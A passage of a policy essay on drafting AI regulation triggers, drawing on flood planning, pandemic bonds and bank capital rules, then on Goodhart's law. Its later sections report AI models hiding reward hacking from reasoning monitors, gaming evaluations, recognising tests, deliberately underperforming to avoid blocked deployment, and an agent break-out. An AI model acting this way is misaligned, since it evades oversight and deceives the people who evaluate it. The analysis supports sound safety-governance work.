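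Some of the missing employees may be working for themselves. One of the studies used payroll records, which don't include the self-employed. Between 2022–23 and 2025, the number of self-employed people without employees rose by 20 percent in the ten most exposed occupations and hardly changed in the ten least exposed. Palagashvili suggests that an early sign of AI's effect could be an application for a business tax number instead of a layoff notice. A rule based on payrolls would count a new freelancer as a lost job, whether that person was thriving or had failed to find an employer.

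Data on AI use should change even earlier. Anthropic tracks which occupations use its Claude models and for what, though it acknowledges that one company's data is incomplete. Business surveys cover more of the economy, but their results depend heavily on how the question is worded. In November 2025 the Census Bureau stopped asking whether firms used AI to produce goods or services and began asking whether they used it in any business function. Reported use rose from 10 to 17 percent, so a trigger set at 15 percent would have fired because of the new wording.

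AI use is also a weak proxy for job loss. In the business data that Palagashvili cites, about 95 percent of firms using AI reported no change in total employment. About 44 percent used it to help workers with their tasks, 10 percent to replace tasks and 11 percent to create new ones.

The headline unemployment rate shows little sign of AI's effects. Palagashvili found no evidence of broad AI-driven job losses in July, and CBS News reported in October that economists had yet to see major displacement. Even if AI caused all 142,393 job cuts that employers blamed on it, and none of those workers had found other jobs, national unemployment would be only about 0.09 percentage points higher.

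The hiring figures are therefore the more useful warning at present, but they are too uncertain to justify a new tax or limits on automation. They could reasonably trigger less drastic steps, such as linking surveys of AI use to hiring records, as Palagashvili recommends, or replacing the states' old benefit systems. New systems would help in the next recession even if AI did not contribute to it.

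## What triggers for floods, epidemics and banks have shown

Few AI triggers have fired, so there is little evidence of how well they work. Coastal planners, the World Bank and bank regulators have used similar rules for longer, and drafters can learn from how some of those rules failed.

### Counting flooded days instead of measuring the sea

Lakes Entrance is a low-lying town on the coast of Victoria, Australia. In response to projections of sea-level rise, the state government quickly imposed policies that restricted building on low land there, which divided the town. The restrictions burdened landowners immediately because of floods that a model predicted would come decades later.

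Barnett, Graham and colleagues tested a different approach in *A local coastal adaptation pathway* (2014). In an adaptation pathway, a community plans a sequence of measures in advance and starts each one when conditions reach a set point. The first measures cost little and keep later options open. A town might improve its drains now, raise the main road once it floods on a certain number of days a year, and consider moving buildings only if flooding gets much worse.

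The researchers found that local people cared more about triggers tied to effects on their own lives, and that working out a pathway helped people with different interests agree. Residents can check how often the road floods without trusting anyone's model. People who doubt the projections can accept the rule because they expect to have to do very little under it. If-then commitments for AI had the same appeal to people who disagreed about how soon dangerous models would arrive.

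Some of the agreement probably came from putting off the cost, though, since it is easier to support moving buildings after some future flood than to pay for it this year. Barnett and colleagues showed that a town could agree on a plan, which they call a low-risk, low-cost way to begin adapting. Their study couldn't show whether the town would carry out the expensive measures when the time came.

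### Leaving time to build

If a rule delays work on a road until flooding is intolerable, the work will be years late. Planners in New Zealand therefore set three levels of flooding. The highest, the adaptation threshold, is the amount the community wants to avoid. The trigger is a lower level, at which the council must commit to the next measure. The signal is lower still, and is the level at which preparation for that decision begins.

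Suppose residents couldn't tolerate a road flooding 10 days a year, the number of flooded days doubles every decade, and raising the road takes 10 years. The council has to decide to raise it when it floods 5 days a year. If the council also needs 10 years to survey the land, consult residents and find the money, it has to start preparing at 2.5 days a year.

The council must still project how fast flooding will increase. If flooded days doubled every five years instead, the decision would have to come at 2.5 days and the preparation at about 0.6. But people who disagree about the projection are now arguing about how early to prepare, which is an easier argument than whether to ban building.

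Bad luck can also set off the trigger early. If the road floods on 2.5 days in an average year, and the flooded days are independent, about 11 percent of years will have 5 or more. Over a decade at that average, the chance of at least one such year is about 68 percent. A better rule would count flooded days over five years, with a threshold of about 21 days instead of 25 because a five-year total lags behind a rising trend. If the average stays at 2.5 days a year, the chance of reaching 21 in a given five-year period is only about 2 percent, though it would be higher in practice because one storm can flood a road for several days.

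### The terms of the pandemic bonds

In 2014 donors were slow to pay for the response to Ebola in West Africa, so the World Bank designed a fund that would pay automatically. Investors bought $320 million of bonds in June 2017, and insurers took on another $105 million of the risk through swaps. If an outbreak met set conditions, some or all of the investors' money would go to poor countries. In return, the investors earned interest 6.5 or 11.1 percentage points above a standard rate (World Bank, 2017). Donors covered the cost. Euromoney's *Saving the world, one bond at a time* reports the Bank's estimate that such a fund could have provided about $100 million by July 2014, a few months after the first reports of the Ebola epidemic.

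For a coronavirus, the World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) lists these conditions, all of which had to hold:

- at least 250 cases, and at least 250 deaths in the developing countries that borrow from the Bank
- at least 20 deaths in each of two or more countries
- laboratory confirmation of more than 20 percent of cases
- at least 12 weeks since the outbreak began
- exponential growth in those countries' cases, as calculated by an outside firm

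None of these conditions depends on an opinion about whether the outbreak is an emergency. They look very good by the usual standards for an observed trigger.

### Ebola in Congo

In 2018 Ebola broke out in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo. The riskier class of bonds covered Ebola and would pay 30 percent of its value after 250 confirmed deaths, 60 percent after 750 and all of it after 2,500. But it would pay only if at least 20 people also died in a neighbouring country, the trade publication Artemis reported at the time. The first payout, including the matching swaps, would total $45 million.

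Confirmed deaths passed the first threshold in December 2018, according to Artemis' *IBRD CAR 111-112*, a running record of the bonds. *The devil's in the detail* (Tacheva, Brown and colleagues, 2025), a critical review of this kind of financing, reports that they had reached 1,700 by July 2019. GlobalCapital's *Pandemic bond's failings don't invalidate ILS yet* later put the toll at 2,169. The virus crossed into Uganda, but only four people died there, and the bonds paid nothing.

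The bonds and swaps would have paid $90 million if 16 more people had died in Uganda and cases had been growing fast enough, even though the epidemic in Congo would have been no worse and Congo would have needed the money about as much.

Madhav, Oppenheim and Stefan (2025), in *Designing Trigger Mechanisms for Epidemic and Pandemic Financing and Response*, partly defend the bonds. The World Bank had meant them for epidemics in several countries, so they think critics should have challenged that choice rather than the trigger's details. The distinction is fair, but it wouldn't have helped anyone in Congo. The focus on several countries also closely matched the West African epidemic, which had spread through Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone, and Madhav and colleagues themselves warn against designing a trigger around the most recent disaster.

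They propose testing a draft rule on past and simulated events, after everyone involved has said which events should trigger it. If someone had asked the donors whether the bonds should pay when 2,000 people died in a single country, and they had said yes, they would have known before 2018 that the wording was wrong.

The fund also had a smaller amount of cash that a committee could release at its discretion. The committee released $61.4 million for this outbreak and an earlier one in Congo, while the automatic part of the fund paid nothing for either.

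### COVID-19

Under the bonds' terms, the COVID-19 outbreak began on 31 December 2019, when China reported it to the World Health Organization, so the 12-week wait ended on 24 March 2020. By then the outbreak had met most of the other conditions. But the first official calculation, in early April, found that cases weren't growing fast enough by the bonds' precise measure, even though the epidemic was spreading rapidly. Artemis suggests that the result came from including China, where the outbreak was already shrinking.

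A second calculation, reported in mid-April, showed that the outbreak had met the growth condition on 31 March. On 27 April the fund divided $195.84 million among 64 countries, an average of about $3 million each. It finished transferring the money by the end of September.

The World Bank points out that its poorest member countries had only 0.62 percent of the world's reported cases when the outbreak met the last condition. By that measure the payment was early, although countries with few tests also report few cases. Donors had paid $107.2 million in premiums, so they got back more than they spent. But the Center for Global Development, a think tank, noted in April 2020 that the Bank had already committed about $10 billion of new money from other sources without waiting for the trigger. That was about 50 times what the bonds paid.

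According to the same analysis, the estimated cost of an effective response to Ebola in 2014 rose from $5 million in the first month to $490 million four months later. At that rate the cost doubled about every 18 days, and a 12-week wait would multiply it by about 24.

The emergency fund was designed to wait 12 weeks because investors wanted to be sure that they would lose their money only in a real emergency. Olga Jonas, a former World Bank economist quoted by GlobalCapital, argued that making the bonds attractive to investors meant making a payout less likely. Madhav and colleagues think the growth condition may have been meant to show that countries would still need the money when it arrived. Each condition has a sensible purpose, but adding another condition that must also be met can only make a trigger fire later or less often. AI developers who help write a rule that would cost them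 money are in the same position as the investors, so drafters should expect them to ask for extra conditions too.

Automatic payments can work well when the event is easy to measure. After the 2010 earthquake in Haiti, a Caribbean insurance fund announced within hours that it would pay, because its trigger was broadly the earthquake's magnitude, which instruments measured as it happened. Nobody had to count deaths or wait to see whether the disaster would grow. The World Bank let its pandemic cover lapse in July 2020.

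### Simple and complex measures of bank capital

Banking offers a more direct comparison between a simple measure and a complex one, because regulators had both for the same banks before the 2008 crisis. Capital is the part of a bank's funding that comes from its owners, and it absorbs losses before lenders and depositors lose anything. Regulators compare it with the bank's assets in two ways:

> leverage ratio = capital ÷ total assets

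> risk-weighted ratio = capital ÷ (the sum of each asset × its risk weight)

A hypothetical bank has $4 billion of capital and $100 billion of assets. It holds $60 billion in mortgage securities, which the rules treat as safe and weight at 20 percent, and $40 billion in business loans, weighted at 100 percent. Its leverage ratio is 4 percent and its risk-weighted ratio is 7.7 percent. If it moves another $30 billion from loans into the securities, the leverage ratio stays at 4 percent but the risk-weighted ratio rises to 14.3 percent, which makes the bank look much safer. But if the securities turn out to be riskier than their 20 percent weight implies and lose 5 percent of their value, the bank loses $4.5 billion, which is more than all its capital.

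The Basel rules, which set international standards for bank capital, became steadily more complex. The 1988 version had 30 pages and five risk weights. Banks exploited these crude weights by moving into assets with low weights, according to a history published by the BIS, the Basel-based organisation of central banks. Regulators responded by letting banks calculate finer weights with their own models. By 2010 the rules filled 616 pages, and a large bank had to make several million calculations to find its capital ratio.

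In *The dog and the frisbee*, Haldane and Madouros (2012), both of the Bank of England, compared how well risk-weighted capital ratios and leverage ratios had warned of bank failures in the financial crisis. They studied about 100 of the world's largest banks, each with more than $100 billion of assets at the end of 2006. Of these, 37 failed in the crisis or needed government intervention. The risk-weighted ratios of the failed banks weren't significantly different from those of the survivors. The failed banks' leverage ratios were on average 1.2 percentage points lower, a difference significant at the 1 percent level.

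Their explanation is that a complex model needs a great deal of data. With too little, it fits accidents of the past as patterns. In one test they simulated asset prices, so they knew the true process. With less than about two years of daily data, a simple model predicted better than the true one. The true model needed about 400 years of data to predict better than a much simpler one. Banks were estimating thousands of risk weights from at most 20 to 30 years of loan data.

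### Where the simple ratio did worse

The result reversed when Haldane and Madouros looked at about 8,500 US banks, most of them small, of which 442 failed. In this larger sample, the risk-weighted ratio was a statistically significant predictor of failure and the leverage ratio was not.

They offer two explanations. Small banks may have simpler risks that a model can capture more easily. Or the leverage ratio may have stopped working because US banks already had to meet one. A bank with $4 billion of capital and a minimum ratio of 4 percent can hold $100 billion of government bonds or $100 billion of credit card loans. The loans are riskier but usually earn more, so the rule gives the bank a reason to choose them, and its leverage ratio is the same either way.

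To test whether complexity improved predictions even for small banks, they compared a model using five indicators of a bank's health with models using only one. They fitted each model to a random sample of the US banks, used it to predict failures among the others, and repeated this 10,000 times. With samples of 100 banks, the five-indicator model did worse than every one-indicator model, and worse than assuming that every bank had the average chance of failing. With 1,000 banks, it did better than that assumption but still worse than one indicator, the share of assets held in cash and similar forms. This supports using simple measures when data are scarce, but it doesn't rule out the second explanation, that banks had taken more risk because of the rule.

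The banking industry makes the same complaint about riskier assets. The Clearing House, an association of large banks, objects in the American Banker article *Setting the record straight on why leverage ratio must change* that the leverage ratio treats deposits at the central bank as no less risky than credit card loans. The objection is sound, although the association's members would benefit from a weaker rule. Haldane and Madouros accept the objection and recommend giving the two ratios similar weight, so that a bank can't satisfy the rules by manipulating only one.

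The finding about the largest banks comes from one crisis, and evidence from other periods is mixed. Among US banks that failed around 1990, the two ratios predicted failure equally well less than two years ahead, but the risk-weighted ratio did better over longer periods.

A good measure also needs a well-chosen threshold. The new Basel rules set the minimum leverage ratio at 3 percent. Haldane and Madouros calculated that, among the largest banks, a minimum of about 4 percent would have best balanced false alarms against misses, and that guarding against failure would have required more than 7 percent. They could calculate this only because they knew which banks had failed.

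### What carries over to AI

The case for simple measures is stronger for AI than for banks, because there are even fewer failures to learn from. Epoch AI has plenty of test results to build a capability index, but nobody has comparable data linking a score to harm. If a regulator combined a dozen warning signs and weighted each by how well it had predicted past AI incidents, the weights would depend on a handful of cases and could change completely after the next one. Counting the signs equally, or using just one, would probably work better. This is a reason to be careful about the proposal in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) to copy banks' risk-weighted buffers.

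A drafter can't tell from the banking evidence which simple measure to use, however. Leverage was the best predictor of failure for the largest banks and cash was the best for small ones, which became clear only after dozens of banks had failed. Like the leverage ratio, training compute is crude and easy to check, but nobody can yet test whether it predicts catastrophe.

New Zealand's three levels transfer well to AI incidents. A rule could treat unauthorised scanning of the internal network as the signal to prepare, an agent's takeover of the developer's own systems as the trigger for stopping a test, and a break-in at another company as the threshold to avoid. A council may have a decade between its signal and its decision, but OpenAI had about a week between the scanning and the takeover, so the developer would have to decide beforehand who can stop the test and how.

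The pandemic bonds show why a drafter should test a definition against events unlike the last one. California's reporting law has already failed such a test, since officials concluded that it didn't cover OpenAI's break-out.

Floods differ from AI in two important ways. Counting flooded days doesn't affect the sea level, but a developer can change how it tests, reports or trains a model once a rule depends on the result. Floods also recur, so a town will usually see its main road under a few centimetres of water many times before the water reaches the houses, and the small floods have the same cause as the large ones. AI-enabled fraud follows this pattern, but an engineered pandemic might have no smaller precedent, so the early signal for it has to come from tests of what a model can do.

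## Checking how the measure will be gamed or misread

Once a rule depends on a number, the people it affects have a reason to change the number. The British economist Charles Goodhart described the result in a 1975 paper on monetary policy, writing that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*). Most people now know Goodhart's law as the claim that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

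The American psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar conclusion about social statistics around the same time. Campbell's law adds that using a statistic to make decisions distorts the process it monitors. His example was school tests, which measure achievement fairly well until raising scores becomes the aim of teaching. After that, the scores are less informative and the teaching is worse. A penalty for every reported AI break-out could have both effects, because companies that searched less for break-outs would give regulators poorer data and fix fewer security holes.

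### Four mechanisms

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, which often occur together.

*Regressional* Goodhart needs no cheating. Suppose a rule delays any model that scores too low on a safety test, and the score is the model's true safety plus noise, such as luck in the choice of questions. The models with the best scores will tend to be both safer and luckier than the rest. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to choosing basketball players by height alone. If true safety and noise both follow a bell curve, then:

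> expected true safety = score × V_true ÷ (V_true + V_noise)

Safety and scores are both measured from the average, and V is the variance, or spread. If the noise varies as much as true safety does, the fraction is one half, so a model that scores 2 units safer than average can be expected to be only 1 unit safer. For a model at the threshold to have an expected true safety 2 units above average, a drafter would have to set the threshold at 4.

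Picking the best of several versions has the same effect. If a developer tests ten versions and submits the one with the best score, that version will on average look 2.2 units safer than a typical one but be only 1.1 units safer, where one unit is a standard deviation of true safety.

*Embedded Agency* considers this the easiest mechanism to deal with, because a tester who knows how noisy the test is can discount the score. But *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that much depends on the kind of noise. With bell-curve noise, the best scores still go to safer models, but if extreme errors are common enough, the relationship can reverse among the top scores. For example, suppose one test in 100 malfunctions and rates the model 5 units safer than average, regardless of how safe it is. About 98 percent of scores of 5 or more would then come from malfunctions.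 The models with those scores would, as a group, be barely safer than average and more dangerous than the models that scored 2.

*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when a measure moves beyond the range in which anyone has checked it. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds what the gauge was built for. The proposed trigger at 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index has this problem because it assumes that danger doubles every 5 points, and nobody has seen how a model behaves 30 points above today's best.

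In *causal* Goodhart, the person using the measure breaks its link to the goal by intervening. For example, building many windmills in a windy place slows the wind that made it a good site. In AI, a regulator might set a trigger based on how often a model's written reasoning mentions cheating, then order any developer whose model exceeds the threshold to train it until the mentions stop. That training would lower the count even if the model kept cheating just as often.

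In *adversarial* Goodhart, someone whose aims differ from the rule-maker's games the measure. The usual example, which may not be true, is that British officials in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras and people began to breed them. A developer facing California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP could stop training at 9.9 × 10^25 and spend the rest of its budget on computation that doesn't count toward the threshold.

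### Google's accidental penalty

In October 2026, Google described a real case of causal Goodhart. During a training run, a penalty for reward hacking, which means getting a good grade without properly doing the task, had accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Developers read a model's reasoning partly to catch reward hacking.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes findings from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) about a small training run that didn't produce any model Google released. During training, open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often related words appeared in the reasoning, fell by 61 percent, but features of the solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26 percent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent.

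If the number of shortcuts the model took rose in proportion to the 26 percent increase, every 100 at the start became 126 by the end. The number it didn't mention in its reasoning rose from about 11 to about 46, so a monitor that relied on the reasoning would have missed about four times as many. The model still mentioned about 80 of the 126, down from 89 of the original 100, but it evidently used far fewer of the words Google was counting. A rule that relaxed restrictions once the count of those words had fallen by half would have done so while the cheating was getting worse.

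One small run can't show how large the effect would be in a frontier model. But in a similar run where the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the fall. Google cites the result as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. It also avoids training models directly against its monitors, according to Mowshowitz's review, *Gemini 4 Argon*.

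### Moving a capability score

Developers have reasons to want high capability scores and reasons to want low ones. Customers compare models by their benchmark results, so a company gains from training towards the test. iDNES.cz's *Gemini 4 míří k uživatelům. Uvnitř Googlu ale budí pochybnosti a rozpaky*, citing Bloomberg, reports that after Google released Gemini 4 Argon, some employees doubted that the model's results matched what it could really do, especially in programming. Others thought Google had caught up with its rivals.

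Models can also inflate their own scores by exploiting gaps in the grading. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often* reports that the testing company Gray Swan found rates of this from 0.8 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Inflated safety scores are worse than inflated capability scores, which only cause false alarms, because they keep a rule from triggering when it should.

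A trigger that delays a release gives the developer a reason to want a low score. The developer can get one without falsifying anything, by making less effort to find out what the model can do. Even a developer that tries hard may not find out. In a pilot risk report, Anthropic (2025) acknowledged that it lacked high confidence in its efforts to draw out its models' capabilities for sabotage. People in industry seem less troubled than others by the limits of testing. In the survey by Schuett and colleagues, private-sector respondents agreed much less than the rest that the limitations of existing tests make capability thresholds hard to set (0.67 against 1.46, on a scale from −2 to 2).

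Choosing which version to test can matter as much as how hard the testers try. Anthropic judged that the released version of Claude Mythos 5.2 hadn't met its line for AI-accelerated research. Mowshowitz points out in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that METR had examined an earlier version that was stronger at AI research. Anthropic may have had ordinary reasons for releasing the weaker one. But if a rule measures only released models, a developer can stay under the line by keeping its strongest version for its own staff or by delaying a release until after a review.

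### Models that recognise tests

A safety test predicts a model's behaviour in real use only if the model behaves similarly during the test. Models can increasingly distinguish tests from real use, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness.

OpenAI reported in March 2026 that the share of alignment tests in which its o3 model's reasoning mentioned being tested rose from 2 percent to 20.6 percent during a stage of training that included no such tests. Later models recognise tests more often. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports Anthropic's finding that awareness of being tested affected a substantive choice in 43 percent of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. Chinese models went from almost no awareness to nearly the level of US models within a few months, according to *Like US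 models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026).

These figures don't show whether the models behave better or worse when they recognise a test. cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic reports how often awareness matters but gives little or no estimate of the size or direction of its effect.

A model may score better when it knows it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment on how often models took a forbidden shortcut in a task designed to tempt them. Claude Fable 5.2 took it 34 percent of the time, but only 7 percent of the time when told that the task was part of a benchmark of its behaviour. The same warning barely affected its predecessor, Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57 to 53 percent. If a rule set its threshold at 20 percent, Fable 5.2 would pass only if it had been told about the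 benchmark. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison uses a single task.

OpenAI found the opposite effect in a larger study, published in November and described in Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how well six models respected warnings in a test and in similar situations during real use. All six did worse on the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Mentions of being evaluated appeared in 57 to 84 percent of test runs and 5 to 24 percent of real cases.

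The models' guesses about the purpose of the test seem to explain much of the gap. Models succeeded 61.3 percent of the time when they correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8 percent of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions planted in their materials, presumably because they mistook the warning for one of those instructions. The test cases only approximately matched the real ones, and six models is a small sample.

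A drafter can't correct for evaluation awareness by adding a fixed margin, because the error can go either way. A model might also score low on a capability test on purpose. OpenAI gave o3 a scenario in which scoring above a set threshold would block the model's deployment. The finished model deliberately underperformed in 10.8 percent of runs, up from 1.7 percent at an earlier stage of training. A trigger that blocks the release of highly capable models creates the same incentive, and o3 is much weaker than today's models.

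### Who writes the risk estimate

Risk estimates are easier to skew than test scores, because they involve more judgement and are usually produced by the company that benefits from a low figure. If an analyst multiplies four probabilities and lowers each by a third, the result falls by a factor of about five ((2/3)^4 ≈ 0.2). A risk of 2.4 percent drops below 0.5 percent, though no single step looks dishonest and the analyst may not notice the effect. Schuett and colleagues' respondents generally agreed that companies might underestimate risks to stay below a threshold, whether intentionally or not.

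A company can also game a measure through how it presents its results. Mowshowitz found that Google's report on Argon compared the model with Gemini 3.8 Flash on some measures and Gemini 3.1 Pro on others, so that Argon always came out ahead. He doubts that any required report would be hard to game for a company that wanted to. In his commentary on Amodei's proposals, he notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework for California's law and kept another as its real policy. He still values the companies' reports, which often reveal things that embarrass the companies. This suggests that the reports are useful now partly because little depends on them. If a high figure could block a release, a company would have much more reason to leave out the embarrassing parts.

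### Moving an observed count

Observed effects can also be gamed, though by different people. A developer's researchers can influence a test score, but the count of incidents depends on security staff, lawyers and customers, and the count of lost jobs depends on thousands of employers. These groups can change what gets recorded without changing how the model performs.

The simplest way for a developer to game a count of reported break-outs is to not look for them. Suppose one developer has 10 break-outs and reviews 90 percent of its records, while another has 40 and reviews 10 percent. The first will report about 9 and the second about 4. A rule triggered by 5 reported break-outs would apply to the careful developer but not to the other.

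A narrow definition can keep a serious event out of the count, as California's did with OpenAI's break-out. A report can also arrive late or never. In 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without the usual model card (a document on a model's abilities and limits), apparently breaking promises it had made to governments, according to Fortune (2025). Google said it had tested the model before release, but outsiders couldn't check this without the card. By contrast, Google's safety report for Argon is 217 pages long.

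People can also relabel what they count. The British government's 2020 target of 100,000 COVID-19 tests a day began as a count of tests carried out and later became a measure of capacity. An employer can call a layoff a restructuring, and New York's layoff notices suggest that many do. Relabelling can also raise a count. If only workers displaced by AI could claim a benefit, workers would have good reason to blame AI for losing their jobs.

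One advantage of observed effects is that the harm often leaves evidence with someone who has no reason to hide it. For example, Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. This advantage disappears when only the developer has records, as with a near miss that never reaches another company.

### How honest numbers mislead

A measure can mislead even if nobody tampers with it. In Gray Swan's tests, Claude Opus 5.5 exploited the grading 4.1 percent of the time. In a different set of tests, peralice found that it cheated about 30 percent of the time. Both figures may be accurate for their own tasks, but neither is the model's general rate of cheating, and a rule with a 10 percent threshold would be triggered by one and not the other. The decimal point in the first figure also makes it look more precise than it is. Gray Swan used 25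 scenarios, and a model that never cheated in 25 independent scenarios could still cheat in up to about 11 percent of similar ones.

People also tend to treat a model below the line as safe, even though one that scores 49 percent is about as dangerous as one that scores 51. Failing to show that a model is over the line is also a weaker finding than showing that it is under. Google reported that it couldn't rule out that Argon, without safeguards, was approaching several of its thresholds, including ones for help with cyberattacks and for evading human oversight. That describes the evidence honestly, but a summary that listed only the thresholds the model had definitely crossed would omit this uncertainty.

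Thresholds can also become less reliable over time. OpenAI warns that a test environment realistic enough for one generation of models may look artificial to the next, so a safety test can stop working even if nobody changes it. A threshold without a number can also shift if evaluators compare each model mainly with the previous one. In one of Anthropic's biology exercises, graders estimated that people working without Mythos 5.2 would have needed 15 working days to reproduce what teams did with it, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. Anthropic decided that the model hadn't reached its second biology threshold. Mowshowitz agreed, but asked what higher number would have met it. If the figure grew by the same proportion with each of the next three models, it would reach about 85 working days, and no single release would stand out as the one that crossed the threshold.

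A vivid case can have more influence than any of these figures. Mowshowitz quotes reasoning in which Argon considers hijacking a compiler (a program that prepares code to run) and decides against it because "I will become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper". The quote shows that a model can think about how researchers will see its behaviour, but it doesn't show how often Argon reasons like this, or what it does when it isn't worried about being caught. A rule shouldn't become stricter or looser because of one transcript unless the behaviour in it would be unacceptable even once.

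### Three questions for a reviewer

A reviewer can check a draft trigger by asking who gains from moving the number, whether they can move it without changing the risk, and what evidence would show that they had done so. The most worrying measures are the ones an interested party can move easily and without leaving a trace.

| Measure | Who gains from moving it? | Can they do it without changing the risk? | What would show it? |
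|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | A developer near the line | Yes, by moving work to a stage the rule doesn't count | A model far more capable than others trained with the same compute |
| Capability score | A developer, which wants it low for the rule and high for customers | Yes, by making little effort to draw out abilities | An outside tester who gets a much higher score from the same model |
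| Risk estimate | The developer that writes it | Yes, by shading several assumptions | A second estimate from the same evidence by someone with no stake in the result |
| Reported incidents | The developer whose model was involved | Yes, by searching less | Victims who report break-ins that the developer missed |
| Layoffs blamed on AI | The employer | Yes, by giving another reason | Statements by the same employer to its investors |
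| Unemployment rate | Politicians in office | Hardly, while the statisticians stay independent | A growing gap between the survey and payroll records |

The last question is usually the hardest because answering it requires a second source of evidence. Google could answer it for its training run because it had examined the model's solutions as well as its reasoning. The penalty would have looked successful if Google had examined only the reasoning.

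## Combining measures and writing the clause

No single measure gives early warning, tracks the harm closely, and is hard for an interested party to influence. A drafter can come closer to all three by combining measures that tend to fail for different reasons.

### "Either" rules and "both" rules

Suppose a regulator has two tests for dangerous models. Each misses 20 percent of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 10 percent of the safe ones, and their errors are independent.

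An "either" rule takes effect when at least one test flags the model. It misses a dangerous model only when both tests miss it, which happens 4 percent of the time (0.2 × 0.2). But either test can wrongly flag a safe model, so false alarms rise to 19 percent (1 − 0.9²). A "both" rule takes effect only when both tests flag the model. This lowers false alarms to 1 percent (0.1 × 0.1) but raises misses to 36 percent (1 − 0.8²).

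For 1,000 models, 20 of them dangerous, the rules give these results:

| Rule | Dangerous models missed | Safe models flagged | Chance that a flagged model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test alone | 4 | 98 | 14% |
| Either test | 0.8 | 186 | 9% |
| Both tests | 7.2 | 10 | 57% |

Which rule is better depends on how bad it is to miss a dangerous model compared with holding back a safe one. With these numbers, the "either" rule is better if a miss is more than about 28 times as bad, and the "both" rule is better otherwise.

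A regulator can also use the same tests to trigger two actions. One flag could require more testing, and two could delay the release. Of the 186 safe models with at least one flag, only about 10 would then have their release delayed.

Adding measures worsens each rule's main error. With five tests this accurate, a rule triggered by any one flag would wrongly flag 41 percent of safe models. A rule that requires all five flags, as the World Bank's pandemic bonds required all their conditions to be met, would miss 67 percent of dangerous models.

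### When two measures share a source

The arithmetic changes if both measures, such as a capability score and a count of break-outs, come from the same company's reports. If whatever leads the company to understate one also leads it to understate the other, the two measures are always wrong together. Whether the rule is triggered by either measure or requires both, it then has 20 percent misses and 10 percent false alarms, the same as one test alone. If the second measure repeats the first in half of cases and is independent in the rest, a rule triggered by either measure misses 12 percent of dangerous models instead of 4.

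Shared sources can be hard to spot. The Next Web (2026) described investigators who relied on an AI model even though a version of that model had taken part in the incident. They couldn't rule out that it had "lied or deliberately presented a misleading picture". The company under investigation had supplied the model and paid for the investigation.

A drafter should check where each measure comes from before treating it as independent evidence. A test score from an outside evaluator, a break-in that the victim reports, and a cloud provider's record of computing time are much less likely to fail together than three figures from one company's safety team.

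### A cheap filter before a closer test

Testing every model carefully would be expensive, so many proposals start with a cheap measure and test only the models it picks out. This is a "both" rule applied in sequence. A dangerous model escapes the rule if either stage misses it, so the first stage has to err toward picking out too many models.

Suppose a training-compute threshold misses 2 percent of the dangerous models and flags half of the safe ones for closer testing. The regulator then runs the closer test, which still misses 20 percent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10 percent of safe ones, on about 510 models instead of 1,000. It wrongly flags 49 safe models instead of 98, and the two stages together miss 4.3 dangerous models instead of 4. The reduction in testing and false alarms is well worth the small increase in misses. If the compute threshold missed 20 percent of the dangerous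 models, the two stages would miss 7.2, and improving the second test couldn't catch the dangerous models that never reached it.

Heim and Koessler recommend using compute as the first filter and evaluations as the second. They would also let compute alone trigger some precautionary safeguards, as long as the developer can drop them if evaluations show they are unnecessary. This helps when the safeguards take longer to build than the tests take to run. They suggest adding the number of users as a measure, to catch a modest model that many people rely on. Nobody can count users before release, so this measure would give the regulator a second chance at models the first filter let through.

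### A warning band below the action line

A rule with a single threshold has to treat a model just below it as safe. Adding a lower warning threshold, like the signal in New Zealand's flood plans, creates a range in which the developer must prepare but doesn't yet have to stop. If scores rise by 5 points a month and the safeguards take four months to build, the warning threshold should be 20 points below the threshold for stopping.

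A band also covers ambiguous results. Anthropic found that its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but that result was ambiguous too, and such trials take so long that stronger models are released before they finish. The company called this a "zone of ambiguity" and applied the safeguards as a precaution. A written rule could have required the same thing by stating what happens when a developer can't show whether a model is over or under the line.

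### Pairing a danger with a safeguard

Many triggers measure the danger fairly precisely but require only "appropriate" protection. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) applies a stricter standard from risk management. A key risk indicator measures how dangerous the model is, and a key control indicator measures how well the safeguards work. Once the risk indicator crosses its threshold, the control indicator must reach its own threshold, and the developer pauses if it can't.

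The invented hacking estimate produced a pair like this, with 30 percent of failed attacks turned into successful ones and a 12 percent chance of getting past the safeguards. Testers can measure both figures, and a good result on one cannot make up for a failure on the other, as it could if a capability score and a safeguard score were averaged.

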